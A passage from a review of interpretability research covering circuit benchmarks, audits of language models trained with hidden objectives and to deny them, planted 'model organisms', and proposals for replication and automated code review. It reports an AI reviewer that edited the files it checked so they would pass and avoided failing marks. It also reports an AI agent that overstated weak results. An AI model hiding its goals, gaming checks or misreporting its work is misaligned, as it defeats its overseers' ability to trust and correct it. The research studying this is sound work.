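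Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Backup heads can make such tests misleading, because a connection looks unimportant if another takes over when it is removed. The smaller sample means the table is not a fair test of exact patching in principle, though anyone using it on a large model would also find it slow.

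The known-circuit result comes from a single small network, where random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little. Small differences in distance also mean little, because the scale runs over all circuit sizes. A method would still score about 0.05 if its circuits reproduced nothing until they held 5% of the connections and everything from then on. The benchmark therefore gives very little weight to the smallest circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to read.

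EAP-IG between inputs had the best average across both scores. Methods that replace activations with those from a contrasting prompt also beat methods that use averages, but MIB's own tests use contrasting prompts, and Mueller and colleagues say this was to be expected. On the known circuit, EAP did slightly better with averages (0.78) than with contrasting prompts (0.73).

### Looking for a variable that may not be there

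MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores the result of one step in a calculation. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one. If a model does the same, replacing its stored carry with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change its answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) led this track. It averaged 77% across layers on the position of the right answer in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, compared with 63% for choosing individual numbers from the activation, 51% for choosing features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 44% for swapping the whole activation. DAS had an advantage because it builds its directions using the hypothesis that the test checks. SAE features are built without that hypothesis, but the individual numbers don't depend on it either,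 and they scored higher than the SAE features.

No method found a convincing "carry" in either model tested. In Gemma, DAS scored 31% and swapping the whole activation scored 29%. The models may not carry a one at all, or they may represent it in a way that these methods miss. This track doesn't have a known answer in the way that Tracr does, so a score may be low because the method failed or because the hypothesis is wrong.

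Later in 2025, teams competed to improve benchmark scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. On circuits, combining several existing methods gave GPT-2 a performance ratio of 2.43, up from 1.85 with EAP-IG between inputs. Another entry filtered out connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data, the kind of instability that Méloux and colleagues had measured. Its distance on name completion was as low as or lower than those of earlier methods in three of the four models, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

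One team beat DAS at finding stored variables by adding non-linear steps. For the country a city belongs to, the average score in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that this may not be progress, because Sutter and colleagues had proved that a flexible enough map can find a variable the model does not contain. Two details are reassuring. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, and on the doubtful "carry" the simpler one scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. A method that could invent any variable should have done better there. Still, a method can raise its leaderboard score by inventing a variable as well as by discovering one.

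### SAEBench and the usual measures of quality

SAEBench (2025) found that better results on the standard measures researchers had used to improve SAEs, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably bring better results on practical measures. Its developers trained over 200 SAEs of eight designs and scored them on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse than its rivals on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts, and this lead grew as the SAEs got larger.

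A team that judged designs only by reconstruction would have rejected that design. But SAEBench compares SAEs only with one another, so the best SAE on it could still perform worse than a linear probe.

### Audits of models with something to hide

Researchers can plant a more realistic flaw in a language model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the 52 false beliefs about reward models that the training had instilled, for example that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs.

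Three of the four teams succeeded, and looking through SAE features was one of the techniques that worked. But people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise, so researchers cannot use it to compare a dozen tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it.

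The agent can always chat with the model, and in each trial it gets at most one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The agent audits every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
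| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Each uses a second language model to generate varied prompts, and without this help the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

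Tools that use the model's internals helped only with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

SAEs had one clear success, with a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this hostility in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which drew its attention to features about governing AI. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes in 16 attempts.

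The success rate measures the tool and the agent together. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE produced features about the format of competitive programming problems. Despite this clue, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might have got more from the same tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues say further work on how agents use the tools would probably raise the scores.

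### How the planting affects the result

Researchers often call models with a planted behaviour "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The comparison holds only if a planted behaviour resembles one that arises by itself, but narrow training can leave traces that make the planted behaviour much easier to find. *Diff Mining* compares a model's predictions with those of a reference model. For Anthropic's audited model, the words it found included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs.

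In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method used to plant a quirk in a model affects whether interpretability tools can identify it. They gave 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a liking for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internals with four tools.

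Tools' success at finding the same quirk at a similar strength usually varied a great deal with the training method. No method consistently made quirks easiest to find across different quirks, tools and types of model. Quirks that the researchers had worked into a model's normal training data were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and quirks learned by imitating another model were generally much harder still. A tool's score on one set of model organisms is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another set, let alone on a natural flaw.

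Planting a behaviour carelessly can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined a published set of models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had reduced the models' score for ordinary conversation to 85.7% of the original model's. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain a decision.

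Retraining the models by a gentler method restored most of what they had lost. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. By the researchers' count, all 11 earlier projects they reviewed measured whether the planted behaviour took hold, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. AuditBench, one of the 11, did check whether its models still followed instructions.

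A natural next step is to test the tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search a model's answers to real users for anything odd, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of Gemma's 30 answers about a short piece of code gave a function's output range as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

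Thousands of such experiments supplied the correct answers for the benchmark. The researchers showed another agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15. The agent could use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in audits of planted behaviours. One was an SAE, and the other two described activations in ordinary language.

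None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictor models from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no reason to want this outcome.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier because they introduce something out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools often detected the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the output of one language-based tool stated that link in only 0.6% of cases.

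The test excludes activation patching and steering because a tool that can intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. It also covers only behaviours that an edited prompt can explain, and nobody needs an interpretability tool for those. The researchers accept this, but argue that tools matter most when nothing else can check their answers, such as when judging whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They argue that a tool's failure on questions with checkable answers gives reason to doubt its answers to the others.

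### Whether the field should have benchmarks yet

Not everyone wants more of these tests. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers are still working out the goals of interpretability. They want researchers to explore freely, without benchmarks or settled conventions about what counts as a result.

The MIB paper accepts one premise of this argument when it calls a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". If nobody yet knows what is important, a benchmark may entrench the wrong priorities, much as reconstruction error did in SAE research.

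Potts is wary of this freedom partly because he began his career in linguistics, which still works in this exploratory way. Noam Chomsky called his approach to grammar a "program" in 1995 to avoid presenting it as a finished theory, and linguists joke that after 30 years of intense study it still isn't one.

His main objection is that without shared tests, which ideas get attention depends on fashion and prestige. Shared tests let an unknown researcher with an odd idea get noticed by doing well. He admits to some sour grapes about Anthropic's influence, and he grants that benchmarks can keep people refining old ideas instead of trying new ones. He proposes making more benchmarks to fix this. AxBench was cheap to build, and he reckons that Anthropic could easily afford to produce a similar test every week.

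The work on model organisms is evidence against the claim that benchmarks take little effort. Writing a test may take a few months, but finding out whether it measures the right thing can take much longer. If researchers produced a new benchmark every week, someone would have to check each one. Szablewski and colleagues had to train 61 models, and 96 more by imitation, to show that scores on planted behaviours depend on how the behaviours were planted.

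But frequent new tests would also help stop researchers from tuning their methods to whatever the test rewards. MIB's private test set stops them from fitting its examples, and its designers chose two tasks that few or no researchers had studied, to see whether earlier progress was real. Neither precaution helps if the score rewards the wrong thing. For example, if non-linear methods do create variables that aren't in the model, they will do so on private data too.

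Tools used for exploration can also be tested: they should at least suggest something a reader would not have thought of anyway. People often defend the newer tools as a source of hypotheses that others can check later. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which one of these tools had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In each case, a language model could produce the same hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, but the comparison was easy to make.

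Olah and Jermyn's argument is strongest for research that reports something new inside a network. The curve detectors needed careful tests of their own, and no leaderboard at the time would have led anyone to them. The argument is much weaker for claims that a method improves on others, because those claims require a comparison. *Towards Monosemanticity* and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration were exploratory research, but researchers then treated them as proof that SAEs were the best tool available, which neither had tested.

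## Why weak work gets through, and proposals for disclosure, replication and review

In most of machine learning, a public test score exposes bad ideas quickly. Researchers test a new way of training image classifiers on the same labelled pictures as everyone else, and soon drop it if accuracy doesn't rise. They can therefore be careless about statistics and still make progress. Many interpretability researchers have kept these habits, although they have no comparable score to show when they have misunderstood a network. Some in the field blame this for a recurring cycle, in which saliency maps, labelled neurons and then sparse autoencoders (SAEs) caused great excitement until follow-up work found that much of the apparent insight was noise or held only for selected examples.

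Benchmarks with known answers help catch some mistakes, but nobody knows the correct answers for an ordinary language model. Other people therefore have to catch the rest by reviewing papers, repeating experiments or remembering that someone met the same problem years ago, and the way the field grew made this harder.

### Forums, newcomers and two separate communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that until mid-2023 mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people who worried about AI risk advised against academic publication because they thought it would help others build dangerous systems. As a result, outside referees saw little of the work.

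A lack of peer review explains only part of the problem. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the study of name completion in GPT-2 small, although the circuit's score turned out to depend heavily on the kind of ablation. Both conflicting accounts of how a small network combines shuffles also passed peer review.

Saphra and Wiegreffe put more weight on a split between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been examining the insides of language models since at least 2016. Their workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" separately, in 2020, for research on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many people had begun to distrust. When his group turned to language models in 2021, NLP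 researchers were already using probes, neuron studies and causal interventions. Many of the researchers who followed his group came from outside NLP and did not know about the earlier work. Reading lists in popular guides for newcomers still began with work from 2021 or 2022.

NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, wrote that a prominent paper on controlling language models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Whether research was called "mechanistic" also came to depend on who had done it. A popular guide by Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but did not count the paper it credited with inventing the method.

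Because of this split, researchers learn the same lesson twice. By 2019 NLP researchers knew that a probe could seem to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, and Hewitt and Liang had proposed their control tasks. SAEs raise the same question. Anthropic compared trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer early on, but SAEs had been popular for over a year before Heap and colleagues made the comparison on much larger language models and found that the usual labelling scores barely differed between the two. NLP researchers had also used an SAE as early as 2017, in a method called SPINE that made word representations easier to interpret.

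Many NLP researchers, for their part, didn't read the forums and had no idea that the mechanistic community existed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports the mechanistic side's reply that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This reply has some merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together, and that mechanistic researchers more often used interventions to check what they read from a model's attention. They also credit the mechanistic community with making the whole subject popular.

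As the field became popular, many people joined at the start of their careers, often through training programmes and with grants from charities concerned about AI risk. Many took their topics from a few well-known groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* from 2024 alone. When so many projects start from the same assumption, their agreement is weak evidence for it. The field also converged quickly on SAEs, so few people were working on alternatives that might have exposed a fault.

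### Why few people repeat the work

Some replications cost too much for a university group. Potts's estimate of more than $200,000 for retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs starts from Google DeepMind's statement that the project used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, which was 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Potts assumed chips that could do 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would run at half that speed in practice:

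computation = 0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations

time = 6.3 × 10²² / 10¹⁴ = 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 175,000 hours on one chip

cost = 175,000 × $1.20 to $2.00 an hour ≈ $210,000 to $350,000

This leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models to produce the activations and the cost of storing those activations, which took up about 20 million gigabytes. Potts also thinks his assumed speed may be too high, because Google DeepMind seems to have used more precise arithmetic, which runs more slowly.

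Few researchers need to repeat the whole project, because anyone can download the finished SAEs. The cost of training matters for questions that researchers can't answer with the released SAEs. For example, these all started from the same random seed, so a researcher who wants to know which features depend on the seed has to train new ones. Many other checks need little compute. Makelov and colleagues exposed the patching illusion in GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary computer.

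A lack of reward may be a bigger obstacle to checking published work than a lack of money. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers have deadlines for new papers, while checking a small part of someone else's paper takes time and brings little prestige. A failed replication may not be enough for a paper, so it ends up in a forum comment or a private message.

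Potts doesn't think any of this makes interpretability worse than neighbouring fields. In his view, its researchers agonise over methods and minor setbacks more than anyone else in AI because they are still working out their goals. He compares them with researchers in post-training, the stage at which companies turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. By mid-2026, some reports had attributed supposed breakthroughs in post-training to test questions that had leaked into the training data, while other papers had reported the opposite. Post-training researchers continued their work, and none of them declared a crisis.

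This is a fair warning against judging a field by how much its researchers criticise it, and it shows that a public score can mislead people too. But Potts has no count of failed findings in either field. Post-training researchers can also discover their mistakes later, when the model performs badly for customers, whereas a wrong account of an attention head may never cause anyone a problem.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

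Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers who make causal claims to state their identification assumptions, as economists are expected to. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the causal claim. For example, if people who took a training course earn more than people who did not, economists can conclude that the course raised wages only if the two groups would otherwise have earned the same, which they cannot check from the wages alone.

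They name three assumptions for activation patching. The components under study must account for every route by which the model produces the behaviour. The patch must not open a route the model does not normally use. The score must measure the behaviour the researcher cares about. Claims about SAE features need other assumptions, for instance that the SAE has found the model's own features rather than one of several equally good sets.

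Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers report a good score where they should state an assumption. A high faithfulness score measures what happened during an intervention, but it doesn't show why the result singles out one mechanism. They audited ten well-known papers along four dimensions to see how common this practice is.

| Dimension | Results for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Whether the abstract claims a cause | 2 claimed one openly without saying what justified it; 8 only implied one |
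| Whether the main text states the assumptions | 6 discussed them in part; 4 not at all; none had a separate section |
| Whether the researchers tried to prove an assumption wrong | 3 checked how sensitive their results were; 7 did neither |
| Whether a score stands in for the assumptions | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were Makelov and colleagues' study of patching illusions and a study of the reliability of causal probing methods. Both aimed to expose faults in a method, so Lin and Liu suspect that researchers make the distinction only when it is their subject.

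Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and Lin and Liu say so. They chose the papers by hand, and only one person coded them. Even if they had drawn the ten at random, finding no separate section on assumptions would be compatible with as many as a quarter of all papers having one. (If 26% had one, ten random papers would all lack it about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.)

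Lin and Liu also misdescribe some of the papers in their audit. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the name-completion circuit has 26. They also write that *Towards Monosemanticity* studied GPT-2, but it studied a one-layer transformer. More seriously, they record no attempt by Wang and colleagues to prove an assumption wrong, even though that study's completeness test, which the circuit partly failed, comes close to testing the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list.

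Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. The coders again found no sections on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper has such a section. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of papers that used a score in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. They argue that the disagreements support their case because they show how unclear the papers are, but unclear coding rules would have caused the same disagreements.

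Lin and Liu's argument doesn't rely on these numbers, because a causal claim depends on assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association, and to name the kind of evidence that supports a causal claim. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. For each important assumption, they would test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails.

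The patching illusion is an example of a problem this could help catch. If researchers had to write "this patch does not open a route that the model normally leaves unused", they would have a reason to look for such a route, and referees would know to ask about it. Makelov and colleagues raised the question only after others had been using these patches for some time.

Writing the section takes perhaps a day, but testing the assumptions can take far longer. Authors could copy a stock paragraph into every paper, though Lin and Liu hope referees would notice. Because the rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, some authors may describe their results more modestly to avoid them, which would often be an improvement. Lin and Liu have not tried the scheme on new papers, so the evidence that it works comes from economics. There it has made clearer what people disagree about when they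 argue about causes, but it has not ended those arguments.

### Pass marks fixed before the analysis

A researcher who sees a result before deciding what would count as success can usually find a way to describe it as a success. For example, they can say that a circuit that recovers 60% of a model's performance "captures most of the behaviour". One remedy is to decide in advance what result would count as failure.

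In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets are properly nested. He set four pass marks for an explanation of the network. The first uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ.

| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation's predictions and the network's | KL divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
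| The explanation's weights and the network's | Squared error below 0.001 | Zero by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

McCann had planned to write a program for the task and turn it into a transformer with Tracr. He did not have access to Tracr, and he also worried that such a program would reflect his own ideas instead of how the network worked. So he built the explanation from the trained network's weights, which guaranteed that the weights would match, and added notes on what each part does.

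The predictions of patching effects have a similar history. The plan was to estimate each effect from the gradient, as edge attribution patching does. Across five networks, the correlations between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the pass mark. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path from one activation to the other, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. A theorem guarantees that this sum equals the measured effect apart from rounding, so the high correlation shows only that the calculation works.

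McCann explains all this and tells readers not to treat the automatic passes as evidence that he understood the mechanism. Still, his account shows the weakness of fixed pass marks, because he kept the numbers but changed what they measured. He says his only departure from the original plan was one change to the training procedure, but by his own account he also replaced the kind of explanation and the way of predicting effects.

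The pass marks were more useful when he applied the explanation to other networks he had trained on the same task from different starting weights. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, which he might have called partial agreement without a pass mark. Because they fell below it, he looked for a cause, and proposed that the networks carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates.

An SAE trained on one network reconstructed a second network's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann rotated the second network's activations to match the first's, the SAE did nearly as well as one trained on the second network. He found the same in nine small Pythia language models. The result comes from one independent researcher, and others still need to replicate it.

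Fixed pass marks are easy to write down, but nobody has a good argument for setting one at 0.99 rather than 0.95. They also suit the end of a project better than the beginning, because someone exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't yet know what to measure.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues propose to change what happens after a paper appears. They begin with the conflicting accounts of the shuffling network, which a third team partly reconciled. They argue that until then readers had no obvious way to learn which account to trust, and that a hospital or a regulator could not work with such uncertainty.

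Lan and colleagues suggest a public website where researchers would post work that doesn't amount to a paper, such as replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and objections to a single graph. Some of this work already exists but is hard to find. For example, after the name-completion study came out, a researcher re-tested its circuit with causal scrubbing and posted the result in a LessWrong comment. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original gap between the names' scores. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and Lan and colleagues think someone else might have settled the question if more people had seen the comment.

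The site would also record what each claim depends on. Suppose a paper concludes that an SAE has found learned concepts because its features have high labelling scores. If another team then finds that random networks score about as well, the site would warn everyone who follows the first claim. Researchers would also debate proposed guidelines on the site, and the best guidelines would become standards for professional auditors.

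Lan and colleagues illustrate what an auditor might do with an invented study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study looks careful, and the auditors can reproduce its main graphs. But it measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". A patch could raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 while also raising the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6, so the model would still favour "non-urgent" by two to one. When the auditors compare the two answers directly, they find that several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the wrong one.

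The example is a good one because an exact replication would repeat the fault. The need for a new website is less clear. A referee with a list of common mistakes could have found this one, and such a list takes much less work than a website. The dispute over the shuffling network took new research to settle, so comments alone would not have been enough, though a shared record could have made the conflict easier to notice.

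The site would be of little use unless many researchers took part. To encourage them, Lan and colleagues want it to display each person's reviews and replications on a public profile, much as programmers show their code to employers. They also want it to credit people who contribute part of a result. It is unknown whether universities would value such a profile. Weighting votes by reputation could also reproduce the deference to famous groups that the site is supposed to correct, so they suggest anonymous accounts and several ways of sorting comments to limit this.

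Some researchers object that it is too early for standards, or that standards would discourage unusual work. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They cite a published biology standard that specifies what researchers must report about certain genetic experiments so that others can interpret and repeat the experiments. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

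### Having software agents run the code

Referees usually read a paper without running its code, because they lack the time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system that runs the code (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and receives the research plan, code, data and written report.

One agent checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the researchers did what they planned. Another runs the code. A third repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report, so it cannot copy the answers, and a fourth compares the new numbers with the old, allowing a difference of up to 5%. The system also tests the finding on another model or on new data. It marks each check as a pass or a fail on a fixed list.

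Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, only ten of which were written by people. An AI agent produced the other 20. Ten of those tried to repeat known studies, and ten investigated open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. These figures sound worse than they are, because a project can fail a check if a single block of code crashes or repeats earlier work.

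Some of the faults were serious. In one project, an AI agent tried to rediscover the name-completion circuit and reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. In another, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, while the repeat gave 0.72. The report also didn't mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples. One of the human projects had published results on probes and on resistance to attacks without the code for either.

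Three people went through the same checklist, with one person checking each project. They found 87 faults, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these, or 77%. It also reported 51 faults that the people had missed, and agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. When Bai and colleagues let it read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45%, and it gave far too many projects failing marks. This is the best evidence for their main claim, that an automated reviewer has to run the code.

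The comparison has weaknesses. The three people co-wrote the paper and also rated the quality of the system's reports, giving it more than 4.7 out of 5. The system ran three times on each project, and a failure in any one run counted as a fault, which makes extra faults more likely. Some of the extra faults may be disagreements about the rules. For instance, people and agents agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30% to 40% of cases. The count of 51 extra faults also seems inconsistent with the paper's appendix, which gives an average of 4.57 per project, or about 137 in all.

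MechEvalAgent saves considerable time. Human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours for projects written by people. MechEvalAgent took about one hour for a human project and usually less than half an hour for the others. But it needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and tracked every change. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving bad marks when a rule was ambiguous.

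Running the code catches crashes, missing files and numbers that don't match, but it doesn't catch wrong interpretations of sound calculations, which account for most of the famous failures in interpretability. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer has the same effect every time someone patches it, and Heap and colleagues could repeatedly label features of random networks. The check on new data would not reliably expose such mistakes either, because a finding passes if the agent can confirm it on a single new example. Bai and colleagues say that a pass does not guarantee good research. They suggest leaving questions of novelty and interpretation to people, who found 20 faults that the system missed.

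### Which reforms anyone has adopted

The move into ordinary academic publishing has gone further than any other change. More mechanistic researchers began submitting to machine learning conferences in 2023, and ICML, one of the leading ones, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2024. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023 to discuss the split. In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, dropped rules on early online publication that had discouraged some mechanistic researchers from submitting. But Saphra and Wiegreffe found that few submitted to the specialised NLP sessions, where the referees would know the older work best.

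Researchers also use shared benchmarks. Four teams took part in BlackboxNLP's 2025 competition, which used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now tries simple methods first and judges projects on practical tasks. More papers now include tests against random networks, but these tests are optional.

The newer proposals have not got that far. Lin and Liu recommend adding their rules to the author checklists at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, but report no conference that has done so. Lan and colleagues published their proposal in the proceedings of ACL's main conference in July 2026, but say their website has no users yet. Two existing projects do part of what they propose. ARBOR, from David Bau's laboratory, lets people post questions and partial results about models that reason step by step, and Second Look Research repeats published work on interpretability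 and AI safety. MechEvalAgent's code is public, but Bai and colleagues describe only their own trial of it. McCann set his pass marks only for his own project.

Leading machine learning conferences already require some of what the reformers want, with forms that ask authors about statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results. Yet when MechEvalAgent checked for error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests behind the main claims, four of the ten human-written projects failed. All 20 projects by AI agents also failed, though no conference had asked those agents to complete a form.
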